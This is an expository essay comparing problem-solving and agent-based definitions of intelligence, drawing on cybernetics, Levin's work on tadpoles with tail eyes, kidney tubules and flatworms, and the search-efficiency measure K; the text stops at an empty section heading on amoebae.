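# Intelligence defined as problem-solving in any action space, compared with agent-based definitions

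## What a definition of intelligence has to do

Intelligence, in the broadest scientific use, is a system's capacity to solve problems and reach goals when circumstances vary. Psychologists have measured it in people for more than a century, researchers in animal behaviour compare it across species, and computer scientists try to build it. Some biologists now also attribute it to single cells, tissues and swarms. These fields have no standard definition of intelligence.

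*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how when researchers mean different things by intelligence, evaluations of AI systems fragment across tasks and research programmes, and the results do not accumulate. Scientists may also disagree over whether a regenerating worm is intelligent even when they agree on every fact about the worm.

Definitions of intelligence differ less than they seem to. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some 70 of them from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. On Legg and Hutter's reading, most treat intelligence as a property of an individual agent that interacts with an environment, tie it to success at some goal, and make it depend on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. A few fit this pattern badly. Marvin Minsky's definition, "the ability to solve hard problems",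 doesn't mention an agent, and neither does Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum's, the power to find an adequate solution quickly in what looks like an immense search space. The main issue between agent-based and problem-solving definitions is whether leaving out the agent does any harm.

### A thermostat as the simplest case

Both families rely on a handful of terms that a household thermostat is enough to explain. Take a room whose occupant has set the dial to 20 °C. The *state* of the system at a given moment is everything about it that bears on what happens next: here, the temperature *T* and whether the heater is on. A *goal* is a state, or a range of states, that the system tends to reach and return to after a disturbance; here it is the range from 19.5 to 20.5 °C. The thermostat has two actions, heater on and heater off, and a *policy*, which is a rule that gives an action for every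 situation:

- if *T* is below 19.5 °C, switch the heater on;
- if *T* is above 20.5 °C, switch it off;
- otherwise leave it as it is.

When someone opens a window and the temperature drops below 19.5 °C, the heater comes on. The room warms, and the heater goes off just above 20.5 °C. Each action changes the temperature, which determines the next action. Engineers call this loop *negative feedback* because each action counteracts the error, the difference between the actual temperature and the set one. Biologists call the same pattern in living bodies homeostasis. A heater on a timer can also switch on and off, and it may hold the room at 20 °C in steady weather. But if someone opens a window, the room stays cold because the temperature doesn't affect the switch.

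Engineers were already familiar with negative feedback by the 1940s. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, mentions steam-engine governors and thermostats, and says that cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, began when the idea was extended to organisms and human action. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow did this in a short essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). They called behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation to some other object or event. A torpedo that steers by signals from its target meets this definition. A clock does not, because its movement, though orderly, is not directed to any final condition, and neither does a gun, because anyone can fire it at random.

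Rosenblueth and colleagues traced the concept of purpose to our awareness of our own voluntary acts, but their test for the torpedo was whether the remaining error steers its behaviour, which doesn't require awareness. A thermostat's goal is likewise a fact about where the temperature goes after a disturbance, and one can check it by opening a window and reading a thermometer. The weakness in their account is the phrase "may be interpreted", which they admitted was vague and which leaves open whose interpretation decides.

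Many people think this use of "goal" is too loose. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)*, the biologist Levin (2022) responds to the complaint that thermostats surely cannot have goals. He argues that true goals, whatever they are, must have evolved from primitive versions, and that simple homeostatic circuits are the ideal candidate, the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity. This shows that goals must have had a simple precursor, but not that the precursor should itself be called a goal. One can accept the evolutionary account and still reserve "goal" for creatures that represent what they are trying to achieve. The thin sense is still useful in practice because it lets researchers describe a cell, a dog and a program in the same terms before they have settled which of these has a mind.

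### Two families of definition

Researchers in one family begin with a problem space: a set of states, the moves between them, and the states that count as solutions. They call a system intelligent to the degree that it gets to the solutions flexibly, whatever its material. *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization* (2026) traces the idea back to William James, the psychologist, who described intelligence as a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it, and forward to Levin and his co-author Chris Fields, for whom cognition is competent navigation in arbitrary spaces. The space need not be the three-dimensional one in which animals run and grasp. Levin counts patterns of gene activity, physiological conditions and anatomical shapes as spaces too. Definitions of this kind are functional, in the sense that they go by what a system does or can do. (In 1943 Rosenblueth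 and colleagues used "functional" the other way round, for the study of an object's inner organisation.)

The other family, standard in AI research, begins with an agent and an environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the usual setup, in which the agent repeatedly sends an action to the environment and receives an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's task is to choose actions that maximize its rewards over time. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) based a working definition of intelligence on this setup: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the definition into a score that adds up expected reward over all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. They included a goal because an agent without one might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but its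 intelligence would be unobservable and make no practical difference.

Both agent-based and problem-solving definitions allow for intelligence without a brain. Legg and Hutter wanted a definition free of "any specific kind of hardware, such as silicon or biological neurons", and Levin holds that no material is privileged. The definitions differ on whether one must identify an agent before one can speak of intelligence.

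To describe the thermostat as an agent, one has to decide where the agent ends and its environment begins. The agent might be the box on the wall, with the heater and the room as its environment, or it might be the box and the heater together. Each choice gives a different set of actions and observations. Someone who begins with the problem space can say that the temperature returns to its range after a disturbance, and leave for later the question of which part is responsible. Levin goes further and holds that an agent's borders can change within its lifetime and that experiments should help to find them.

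Agent-based definitions are also hard to apply to some AI programs. Ng (2025) points out in *On the Definition of Intelligence* that programs that generate images or videos often lack a clearly marked agent and environment, and may have no evident goal or reward. One could treat the user's request as the observation, the picture as the action, and a viewer's rating as the reward. This works, but the analyst has then supplied both the boundary between agent and environment and the goal. Functional definitions require similar choices, since somebody has to decide which states make up the space and which of them count as solutions.

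### Five requirements for a useful notion

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) takes its standard for comparing the many definitions of intelligence from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. On Carnap's view, a scientific definition replaces a loose everyday concept with a more precise one, and is judged by how well it serves scientists' purposes rather than as right or wrong. For example, "fish" once covered roughly everything that lives in the sea, including whales and seals. Zoologists narrowed the term, which lost some of the old usage but gave them a better classification.

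In *Intelligent Behaviour*, the philosopher Coelho Mollo (2022) sets five requirements for a notion of intelligence that psychologists, biologists and AI researchers can share.

A definition of intelligence should be neutral about species. If human abilities are the standard, intelligence is tied to the needs and habits of one animal, and researchers who work on other animals can study only how much they resemble us. The *Columbia Encyclopedia* definition in Legg and Hutter's collection is not neutral, because it lists "using language fluently" among the things intelligence involves, and a crow falls short of that no matter how many new puzzles it solves.

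A definition of intelligence should also apply equally to systems that evolved and systems that were built. In 1937, the psychologist W. V. Bingham defined intelligence as "the ability of an organism to solve new problems". This definition excludes all machines, whatever they can do, because they are not organisms.

A definition of intelligence should allow for what philosophers call multiple realisability, the possibility that different mechanisms produce the same ability. The psychologist Hans Eysenck distinguished three senses of intelligence, and the one he labelled Intelligence A fails this requirement because it is the anatomy and physiology of the brain. Coelho Mollo holds the requirement provisionally. He would drop it if research showed that one particular functional organisation was both necessary and sufficient for intelligence, but he sees no reason to assume so at the start.

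A definition of intelligence should give the term a distinct explanatory role by picking out phenomena that other terms do not already cover. Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray's definition, "cognitive ability", only gives scientists a second name for what they already call cognitive ability.

Finally, a definition should fit scientific practice. Chen's extreme example of a failure defines intelligence as the time a person takes to run 100 metres. That definition is exact, simple and easy to apply, but it has nothing to do with what anyone studies as intelligence. Fitting scientific practice does not require adopting experts' definitions, which conflict and often break the other four rules. Coelho Mollo instead looks for features that recur across those definitions and finds four: generality, flexibility, goal-directedness and adaptivity (past experience informs behaviour). He characterises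 an intelligent system as one whose behaviour shows all four often enough.

*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how researchers currently use the word. It reports complete survey answers from 303 researchers, mostly academics in language technology, machine learning and neighbouring fields. When asked which criteria mattered for their use of the word, 86% chose generalisation and 83% adaptability, which are close to three of Coelho Mollo's features. Only 55% chose goal achievement, which is central to both families of definition. The wording may partly explain this, since the questionnaire described goal achievement as accomplishing defined objectives and optimising for specific tasks, which sounds more like narrow engineering than flexible pursuit of an end. Reasoning, chosen by 83%, is harder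 to reconcile with definitions based only on results, because it is an inner process. Legg and Hutter address this by treating intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and planning, without specifying which capacities a system must have.

The five requirements can also conflict. A definition that is neutral about species, origin and mechanism tends to be broad, and it is hard to give a very broad definition a distinct role. Ng proposes that intelligence is the ability, given examples of a concept, to generate further examples of it. He accepts that a species producing offspring and a company making products under one brand then both count as expressions of intelligence. This definition meets the neutrality requirement, but it is hard to see what a biologist would gain by calling reproduction intelligent.

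### Cognition, rationality and consciousness

To give intelligence a distinct role, a definition must distinguish it from three neighbouring concepts. Coelho Mollo uses "cognition" for the processes inside a system that help to inform its behaviour, such as perception, memory and learning. Some researchers take these processes to be computations over internal representations, which are states that stand in for things outside the system. Others take them to be the processes by which a living thing maintains and organises itself. On either account, cognition includes much that is automatic and stereotyped, such as perceptual biases and fixed routines. Intelligence is a stricter concept because it requires general and flexible behaviour.

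Coelho Mollo argues that calling bacteria and plants slightly intelligent adds little to calling them cognitive. He prefers a threshold for intelligence, though a vague one that bacteria might in principle pass. Levin rejects any sharp cutoff and asks how much cognition each system has, and of what kind. A low level of intelligence can be informative if there is a scale to measure it on, just as a low temperature is. But Coelho Mollo anticipates this reply and argues that once people who treat intelligence as a matter of degree add distinctions fine enough to separate a bacterium from a dog, the two sides differ in little except vocabulary. He seems right about this, so the measurements matter more than whether we call a system intelligent.

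Rationality is narrower, and its meaning varies by field. Philosophers and psychologists usually mean deliberation and reasoning in forming beliefs. Economists and evolutionary biologists mean behaviour that is close to optimal under some model, typically one that maximises reward or reproductive success. In the second sense, a system can be rational in one small domain and nowhere else. Coelho Mollo's examples are Deep Blue and AlphaGo, which chose winning moves at chess and Go but do not count as intelligent on his account because they lack generality. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence is close to the economists' notion of rationality, but it requires the agent to do well across many environments.

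Consciousness, in the sense of having experiences, is also a separate matter. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, 2026) describes the difference between consciousness and intelligence as one between being and doing, and treats the two as independent in principle. Ng gives the example of a small program that solves calculus problems better than most people but that few would call conscious. Among animals the two seem to go together, since those that most people confidently regard as conscious, such as mammals and birds, are also among the most flexible. Chandaria and colleagues warn that this evidence is partly circular, because flexible behaviour is one reason for thinking an animal is conscious.

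None of the definitions in either family settles whether a system has experiences, because neither a score built from rewards nor a description of how a system moves through a problem space shows this. Levin acknowledges the limit and mostly discusses cognitive function. The limit matters because some researchers count consciousness as part of intelligence. In a survey by Højer and colleagues, 35% of respondents chose it as a criterion, each using their own notion of consciousness.

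Chandaria and colleagues also built a statistical model that combines 37 possible signs of consciousness with a user's confidence in rival theories. They ran it on assumed inputs to show how it behaves, not to measure anything. The thermostat scored 0.000, even on the generous assumption that it had two of the 37 signs. On one generous reading of the evidence, a large language model scored 0.793 when most of the weight was on theories concerned with behaviour and computation, but 0.099 when the weight moved to theories concerned with living bodies and their surroundings.

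## Intelligence as skill in moving through a problem space

Biologists who define intelligence by problem-solving often start with a sentence credited to William James: "Intelligence is a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it." Fields and Levin (2022) open *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition* with it, under his name. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, more cautiously call it a definition attributed to him. Levin (2023), in *Bioelectric networks*, quotes a different wording, "the ability to reach the same goal by different means". Both versions resemble a passage in the opening chapter of James's *The Principles of Psychology* (1918), which he finished in 1890, but neither appears in that chapter.

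In the passage, James compares iron filings with Romeo. Filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever instead of going around its edge. Romeo moves towards Juliet just as directly when nothing is in the way, but if there is a wall between them, he soon climbs it or finds a way around. James writes that "the path is fixed" for the filings, and whether it leads to the end depends on accidents, while the lover's end is fixed and his path can change indefinitely. He draws the same contrast between air bubbles, which stay trapped under an upturned jar of water, and a frog, which explores until it finds its way down and around the rim.

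The popular saying is a fair summary of this, with two differences. James was giving a criterion for the presence of mind, not a scale of intelligence. He also thought that an intelligent agent's idea of its goal helps determine what it does to reach it. The modern functional definition drops this condition, so it can apply to a thermostat or a tissue without claiming that either has ideas. James listed the growth of plants and the development of animals among useful processes that most people attribute to automatic mechanism. Levin, however, holds that developing tissues pass James's test for minimal mentality.

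James also describes an experimental version of the test, in which a physiologist alters the machinery and checks whether the useful result stays the same. A headless frog wipes acid off its right knee with its right foot, and if the experimenter amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one. James's contemporaries Pflüger and Lewes argued that a trigger mechanism would only have moved the stump. James did not endorse their conclusion, and in his next chapter he compares the regularity of such movements to that of a jumping-jack. Levin's main examples have the same design, and they raise the same doubt about whether a mechanism could explain the behavior.

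### Levin's definition and the dog behind the fence

Levin defines intelligence as how competently a system navigates any space towards desirable regions "while avoiding being trapped in local minima". He presents this as one conception among many, and chose it because experimenters can apply it to unfamiliar materials.

His illustration of a local minimum is a dog with a fence between it and its goal. Suppose that the dog is at the fence, that a bone lies one metre beyond it, and that the nearest end of the fence is four metres to the left. If the dog only ever makes moves that bring it closer to the bone, it will stay where it is. To get the bone it has to walk to the end of the fence, where it will be √(4² + 1²), or about 4.1 metres, from the bone. In general, a local minimum is a state that is not the goal but from which no single move reduces the distance to the goal. James's filings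 are stuck in one, and so are his bubbles. (In the caption to his drawing Levin calls the trap a local maximum. This is the same idea with the picture upside down, so that height stands for how good a state is.)

The extra distance the dog must accept, about 3.1 metres, acts as a barrier. Levin treats the ability to cross such barriers as a measurable degree of patience or foresight. He thinks a system's intelligence in a given space is roughly proportional to its ability to use memory and prediction to avoid traps. But a dog running at random would also get around the fence eventually, so success alone is weak evidence of foresight unless we also know how long blind search would have taken. Search efficiency is based on that comparison.

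### What makes a set of states a space

Fields and Levin define a space as a collection of states with some notion of similarity, or distance, between them. DNA sequences form a space if the distance between two sequences is the number of positions at which they differ, so GATTACA and GACTATA are a distance of two apart. A problem space also needs solutions, for which Fields and Levin take the states that a system prefers. They treat these as *attractors*, meaning states towards which the system's dynamics carry it.

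In gene expression space, for example, each gene is an axis and the activity of a cell's genes determines its position, so a cell with 20,000 genes is a point in 20,000 dimensions. It moves by turning genes up or down, as flatworms do when they adapt to the poison barium. Physiological space has axes such as the voltage across a cell's membrane. Fields and Levin describe an implanted insulin pump as a simple robot that navigates this space. In anatomical space, which they call morphospace, each point is a possible body shape. Ordinary movement is also navigation, through three-dimensional space, where people most easily recognise intelligence.

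Any table of measurements becomes a space once someone chooses how to measure distance in it, and anything whose measurements change then moves through that space. Fields and Levin acknowledge that biologists usually treat gene-expression space as a way of organising data, and a cell's path through it as a description of a physical process, but they propose treating the cell as an agent that navigates the space. Treating a system this way requires evidence that it has a preferred region and returns to it by routes that depend on where it starts.

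Some of that evidence for anatomical space comes from frogs. As a tadpole becomes a frog, its eyes, nostrils and jaws move to new positions. Levin's group made tadpoles with these organs in the wrong places, and most still became largely normal frogs. The organs took unusual paths, and some overshot and came back. If each organ simply travelled a set distance in a set direction, the frogs' organs would have ended up in the wrong places too. Their movement looks more like the thermostat, which responds to error, than the heater on a timer.

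Fields and Levin also explain how a system could come to have its own spaces, in addition to those scientists use to describe it. They start from the *Markov blanket*, the boundary across which a system and its surroundings affect each other. For a cell, this includes the membrane and the chemical concentrations there. If the boundary has *n* variables, each with at most *m* distinguishable values, Fields and Levin represent its state in a space of *N* = *nm* dimensions. Ten variables with ten values each give 100 dimensions but 10¹⁰ possible combinations of values. An organism could not predict all of these, so it models groups of variables that change together. For example, when an animal walks, the apparent positions of the objects around it shift in a coordinated way, and a model of this pattern is a model of three-dimensional space.

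### Navigation as the reduction of prediction error

Fields and Levin describe navigation in all of these spaces as the same process, in which a system keeps its prediction error low. The system has a model of how its surroundings will affect its boundary. The model need not be conscious or even separate from the body, since the system's structure can itself be the model. When the input differs from the prediction, the system can reduce the error by changing the model, which is learning, or by acting to change the input. The theory of *active inference* treats perception and action together in this way.

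The quantity that the system minimises is *variational free energy*. Despite the name, it is a measure of uncertainty and not of fuel. A common way to write it is

*F* = *D* − ln *p*(*o*)

Here *p*(*o*) is the probability of the observation *o* under the model, so the surprise, −ln *p*(*o*), is large when the observation is improbable. *D* measures how far the system's working guess about the causes of the observation is from the best guess its model allows. *D* is never negative, so *F* is at least as large as the surprise.

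The thermostat from earlier shows how this theory connects prediction with goals. We can treat its target range as its prediction. If the model gives a reading in that range a probability of 0.9 and a reading of 15 °C a probability of 0.01, the surprise is about 0.1 for the first and 4.6 for the second. The thermostat cannot revise its model, so it can reduce the surprise only by heating the room. In this theory, a goal is a state that the system is built to expect. This stretches the everyday meaning of "predict" a good deal, since a person lost in the snow wants to be warm but does not expect to be.

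The proposal lets scientists use the same mathematics for a cell that regulates its genes and an animal that looks for food. It also has some empirical content. Prediction takes energy, so Fields and Levin expect a starved or stressed system's search to decay towards a random walk, and they report that researchers have observed this in cells. But the principle covers too much. By Fields and Levin's own account, it holds for every physical system stable enough to be identified over time, and researchers have even modelled the global climate this way. The principle therefore cannot by itself explain why a dog is more intelligent than the climate. To explain that, Fields and Levin have to look at how the minimising is organised.

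They answer that living things have many levels, and the higher levels reshape the problem for the lower ones. Water running downhill also minimises energy, but no larger system has arranged the slope to serve a goal. In an organism, cells may follow simple local gradients while the organ they belong to changes those gradients, so that the cells' easiest path leads to the organ's goal. Levin's example is a person who locks the refrigerator at night and puts the keys somewhere inconvenient. At midnight the person is hungrier and less patient, but the easiest course is now not to eat.

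### Tadpoles with eyes on their tails

The tadpole experiments test whether an animal can still reach a goal after surgeons have rearranged its sense organs. Tufts University's *Ectopic Eyes Function Without Connection to Brain* (2013) describes the first. Douglas Blackiston and Levin took eye-forming tissue from donor frog embryos, marked it with fluorescent protein, and grafted it towards the rear of other embryos. They also removed the recipients' natural eyes. The grafts grew into eyes, and in some animals the optic nerves reached the spinal cord, but they did not reach the brain in any animal.

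A computer-controlled apparatus then lit parts of each tadpole's dish red or blue and gave a mild shock in the red areas. Just over 19% of the tadpoles whose graft had connected to the spine learned to avoid red. Tadpoles without eyes did not learn to, and neither did those that received no shocks. The eyeless group matters because tadpoles can detect some light without eyes. *Albino Xenopus laevis tadpoles prefer dark environments compared to wild type* (2023) cites evidence that eyeless tadpoles respond to changes in wavelength, possibly through the pineal gland in the brain.

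In a follow-up paper, *Serotonergic stimulation induces nerve growth and promotes visual learning*, Blackiston, Vien and Levin (2017) tried to improve the connection. Fewer than 5% of untreated grafts grew any visible nerves into the host. After treatment with zolmitriptan, a drug that activates certain serotonin receptors, 40% grew dense ones. The learning test had six rounds, each with 20 minutes of training, a 90-minute rest and a 5-minute test without shocks. A tadpole counted as having learned if it spent an average of less than 30% of its time in red over the last three tests.

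| Tadpoles | Learned to avoid red | Followed a rotating pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Normal eyes | 76% | 80% |
| Blind | 5% | 38% |
| Blind, with untreated tail eye | 11% | 32% |
| Blind, with drug-treated tail eye | 33% (8 of 24) | 57% |

The 11% for untreated grafts was not significantly above the 5% for blind animals, but the result for treated grafts was. The second test required more than telling colours apart, because the tadpoles had to swim in the same direction as triangles rotating on a screen beneath them. The treated group again performed between the blind and the normal animals. Blackiston and colleagues looked for labelled graft nerves in the brains of 20 animals and found none. They did not run these tests on blind tadpoles that had received the drug but no graft, but the drug alone is unlikely to explain the learning, because sighted tadpoles raised in it learned less often than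 untreated sighted ones.

Some animals with tail eyes did learn, using an arrangement of eye and nerve that no ancestor had, so evolution had no opportunity to select for this particular solution. Here the end is to avoid the shock, and the means that varies is the route by which information about light reaches the nervous system. Levin writes that these animals can see very well, which is too strong, since two thirds of even the treated group failed to learn.

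A purely mechanistic account would not need to mention goals. In such an account, the drug makes nerves grow, some of them meet nerves that already carry signals to the brain, and the brain links any regular signal with the shock that follows. Blackiston and colleagues suggest a route of this kind, through other nerves in the spinal cord or through sensory systems in the skin. They compare it to devices that let blind people perceive camera images by stimulating the tongue or skin. Nobody has traced the signal, and it is still unclear how the brain could tell that the signal comes from an eye.

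The two accounts are compatible, because a general-purpose learning mechanism is one way of being flexible. An advocate of the functional view can add that it is useful to call the mechanism flexible because it works in arrangements it did not evolve for. The result would support the functional view more strongly if its advocates had predicted it, but Levin said at the time that no one would have guessed it.

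### Kidney tubules made of giant cells

Few people would object to saying that the tadpoles have a goal. The kidney tubule is more controversial because the supposed problem-solver is a group of cells. In the 1940s the biologist Gerhard Fankhauser studied salamanders and newts with extra sets of chromosomes. Cells with more chromosomes are larger, but the animals stay about the same size. In cross-sections of the developing kidney tubules, Fankhauser found that tubules with larger cells had fewer of them around the central channel but were about the same diameter.

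Later authors give different counts. According to Levin, eight to ten cells normally form the ring. *Origins of cellular geometry* (2011) gives five to eight cells for animals with one set of chromosomes, three to five for those with the normal two sets, and one to three for those with five. *What determines cell size?* (2012) gives five or six for normal animals and two flattened, curved cells for those with five sets. All three accounts agree that fewer, larger cells make a tube of similar width. In the most extreme case that Levin and *Origins of cellular geometry* describe, a single cell bends around to enclose the channel.

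Levin and Fields see this as a clear case of reaching the same end by different means. Normally several cells coordinate to form the ring. A single cell has no neighbours to coordinate with, so it must bend its internal skeleton instead. They compare the switch to IQ test questions that require using familiar tools in a new way. The disturbance is also internal, because the cells' own size has changed, and a fixed recipe such as "join eight cells in a ring" could not cope with that.

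*Recounting the history of polyploid research in D. melanogaster* (2025) outlines a mechanistic explanation for the constant size, based on the chemical signals that lay out a body part. How far these signals spread depends on how the molecules diffuse, not on how large the cells are. If this is right, the tubule reaches the right width without any cell or tissue measuring it and correcting errors, which makes it more like the heater on a timer than the thermostat.

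This explanation doesn't cover how a single cell comes to wrap around a channel. *Origins of cellular geometry* describes the mechanism behind Fankhauser's result as completely unexplored, but *What determines cell size?* suggests that cells sense their size and adjust their shape. The question is open for other organs too. *Ploidy and neuron size impact nervous system development and function in Xenopus* (2026) reports that frogs with three sets of chromosomes have fewer, larger neurons and only slightly larger brains, and that it is not known whether an active mechanism senses brain size.

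If an experimenter stretched a half-formed tubule and the cells brought it back to its usual diameter, that would be evidence of feedback. Fankhauser's animals had large cells from the start, so his observations show that the outcome is robust to cell size, but not that anything corrects errors in width. Although the tubule is more striking, the frog faces are therefore stronger evidence of goal-directedness.

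### Persuadability as an experimental test

Levin wants observers who disagree about whether a tissue has goals to settle it by experiment. He places systems on an axis of *persuadability*, according to the kind of intervention that works best for changing what they do. He judges an approach by how much prediction and control it gives for the knowledge and effort it takes.

He marks four points along the axis. To change how a mechanical clock runs, someone has to alter its parts, which requires knowing a lot about how they work. To adjust a thermostat, they only need to know how to read and change the set value, not how the heater produces warmth. A trainer who rewards and punishes an animal doesn't even need to know where it stores its goals, because the animal changes them itself in response to experience. A person may change course after hearing a good argument, which takes very little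 energy to deliver.

Levin gives the example of a pigeon that has to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts. An engineer who treated the bird like a clock would have to read the images from its neurons, classify them, and drive other neurons to make it walk to a button and press it, which nobody can do. A trainer can get the same result with rewards, and people trained animals for thousands of years without knowing how brains work. By the same test, there is no reason to attribute a mind to a vacuum flask. It keeps hot things hot and cold things cold, but supposing that it knows which to do doesn't help anyone predict its behaviour or build a better flask.

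For tissues, the strongest evidence concerns the set value. A piece cut from the middle of a flatworm normally grows one head and one tail. Researchers got such pieces to grow two heads by briefly changing the pattern of voltages across the tissue, without altering the genes. When they later cut the two-headed worms in plain water, the pieces grew two heads again, and a different electrical treatment restored the one-headed form. The researchers did not have to direct how the tissue built a head, just as someone who turns a thermostat's dial does not have to direct the heater. This puts the worm's tissue at about the level of the thermostat. Levin predicts that some tissues belong further along and that rewards and punishments could train them to grow particular structures, but this was still untested in 2022.

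The test works well when one approach is hopeless and another is easy, as with the pigeon. It is harder to apply in less extreme cases, because knowledge, effort and control have no common unit, and the answer depends partly on the experimenter's skills and tools, as Levin accepts.

Persuadability also differs from intelligence as Levin defines it. Deep Blue navigated the space of chess positions very well, and it often gave up a piece for a later advantage, which is what avoiding a local minimum requires. But nobody could have changed how it played by rewarding it or arguing with it; its programmers had to alter the program. Deep Blue is therefore near the clock on the persuadability axis, even though it is highly intelligent within chess by Levin's definition. A system's place on the axis indicates how to influence it, and only indirectly how well it solves problems.

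### From flexibility to scalability

James's formula keeps the goal fixed, which Pezzulo and Levin think leaves something out. They illustrate flexibility with a thirsty person, who always wants water but can open a refrigerator, ask a waiter, drink from a river or, if stranded on an island, light a fire to attract a passing ship. They add a second ability, *scalability*, which is the capacity to take on entirely new problems and goals, including goals in spaces the system did not previously deal with.

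Pezzulo and Levin distinguish making new combinations within a problem space from changing the space itself. They use cooking as an example of the first. Milk, flour and heat at first give only a few products, but each product can become an ingredient. Dough becomes bread, and bread becomes crumbs or a sandwich. The number of possible dishes grows rapidly, but the cook is still working in the space of food. The space itself changes when, for instance, animals that lived in the sea move onto land and face problems that did not exist before. Pezzulo and Levin see the history of life as a series of such expansions, from metabolism and physiology to gene expression, then to anatomy, to movement and finally to language. They say each expansion increased the scale of the goals that living things can pursue, which they call the cognitive light cone.

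The extension captures a difference that flexibility misses, since a system that can only return to one set temperature, however cleverly, seems less intelligent than one that can also take up chess. But scalability is harder to test than flexibility. With a fixed goal, an experimenter can disturb the system and see whether it reaches the goal again. If the system can also change its goal, the experimenter needs some way to tell a new goal from a failure to reach the old one. A tadpole that stops avoiding red light, for example, might have adopted a new goal or forgotten its training.

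It is also unclear what scales. A person can take up a new goal in an afternoon, but fish moved onto land only through many generations of mutation and selection. Pezzulo and Levin group these together because they regard intelligence as cumulative across the history of life. Comparing two particular systems, such as a worm and a computer program, requires separating what each can do in its own lifetime from what its ancestors or designers did for it. Pezzulo and Levin offer scalability partly as a guide for building machines, and they disclose that a company working on biologically inspired AI sponsors research in Levin's laboratory.

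## Measuring intelligence against blind search

In *Cognition all the way down 2.0* (2025), Robert Chis-Ciure, a researcher at the University of Sussex, and Levin measure how much better than blind search a system does, whether it is a dog getting around a fence or a cell looking for food. They call this measure search efficiency, or *K*. They offer it partly as an answer to critics who say that words such as "learning" and "decision" become metaphors when biologists apply them to cells. Two biologists who disagree about whether an amoeba decides anything could still agree on how much faster than chance it reaches its destination.

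### The five parts of a problem space

The idea of a problem space comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, who in 1972 described human problem-solving as a search. Someone working on a puzzle has a starting state, a goal state and a set of *operators*, which are moves that turn one state into another. The number of possible sequences of moves grows exponentially with their length. With ten moves to choose from at each step, there are a hundred sequences of two moves and ten billion sequences of ten. In their Turing Award lecture, published in 1976, Newell and Simon said that the task of intelligence is "to avert the ever-present threat of the exponential explosion of search".

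Newell and Simon mainly used states and operators to define the space, and treated everything else as part of the searcher's strategy. Chis-Ciure and Levin put five parts into the space itself:

*P* = ⟨*S*, *O*, *C*, *E*, *H*⟩

The dog behind the fence can illustrate all five. Suppose it stands in a narrow passage that runs four metres along the fence, one metre around the end, and four metres back along the other side to the bone. A wall closes the passage behind the dog.

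- The *states* (*S*) are the configurations that matter to the problem. Here they are ten positions a metre apart, with the dog at one end and the bone at the other.
- The *operators* (*O*) are the elementary moves, here a step of one metre forwards or backwards. Each has a cost, which could be in seconds, in joules or in any other unit that suits the problem.
- The *constraints* (*C*) are the moves that physics rules out in a given state, such as a step through the fence.
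- The *evaluation* (*E*) gives each state a number for how good or bad it is for the system. For the dog this could be the straight-line distance to the bone.
- The *horizon* (*H*) is the number of steps that the system looks ahead. This dog has to look nine steps ahead before it finds a position closer to the bone than the one it is in.

Chis-Ciure and Levin include the last three because organisms often change them. A dog that digs under the fence removes a constraint and shortens its route from nine steps to one or two. They argue that loosening a constraint sometimes helps an organism more than gaining another operator, since an operator that duplicates an existing move doesn't let the organism reach any new states.

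They then define intelligence as a system's capacity to reach the goal states it prefers under *E*, given its constraints and horizon, despite unforeseen obstacles. An obstacle is an extra constraint that the system discovers only when the constraint comes within its horizon. This is close to Levin's verbal definition of intelligence as competent navigation, but a biologist now has to specify what each term stands for.

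### What K measures

The degree of a system's intelligence in a given problem space is its search efficiency there:

*K* = log₁₀(*B* / *A*)

*A* is the system's average cost of getting from a starting state to a goal state, and *B* is the average cost by blind search. A blind searcher picks with equal probability among the moves that the constraints allow. In the dog's passage, a blind searcher steps forwards or backwards with equal chance, except at the wall, where it can only go forwards. It takes 9² = 81 steps on average to reach the bone. A dog that walks straight there takes nine, so its *K* is log₁₀(81/9), or about 0.95.

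A *K* of 0 means that the system does no better than chance. At *K* = 1 its search takes a tenth of the effort of blind search, and at *K* = 2 a hundredth. Each increase of 1 in *K* equals about 3.3 bits. *K* can also be negative. If a fence separates a dog from a bone and the dog only makes moves that bring it closer to the bone, it will never get around the fence. Its search effort then counts as infinite and it gets the worst possible score, even though a random walker would eventually reach the bone. A positive score is weaker evidence of intelligence than it may seem, since even a ball rolling downhill scores above zero.

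Because the scale is logarithmic, Chis-Ciure and Levin can put an amoeba, a flatworm and a piece of brain on one axis. *K* corrects only partly for the difficulty of the task, although they say that it does correct for it, because blind search and the agent both need more steps in a larger space. If the passage were 90 steps long, blind search would take 8,100 steps and the dog 90, and *K* would be 1.95 instead of 0.95, even though the dog would still only be walking straight ahead. *K* is therefore a score for one performance of one task, and a longer task of the same kind can raise it.

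*K* values can also be added together when the reductions in effort multiply, as Chis-Ciure and Levin specify. Suppose that an animal's sense of smell cuts the effort of finding food from 10,000 units to 100, and its memory cuts it further to 10. Smell then contributes 2, memory contributes 1, and the animal's *K* is 3. This could help biologists work out where an animal's advantage comes from. The reductions don't multiply across a series of separate tasks, so *K* values for those tasks can't be added. An animal that uses 10 units to find water and 10 to find food, where a blind searcher would use 100 for each, has a *K* of 1 for each task and still has a *K* of 1 for both together, because 200/20 is also 10.

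### An amoeba following a chemical gradient

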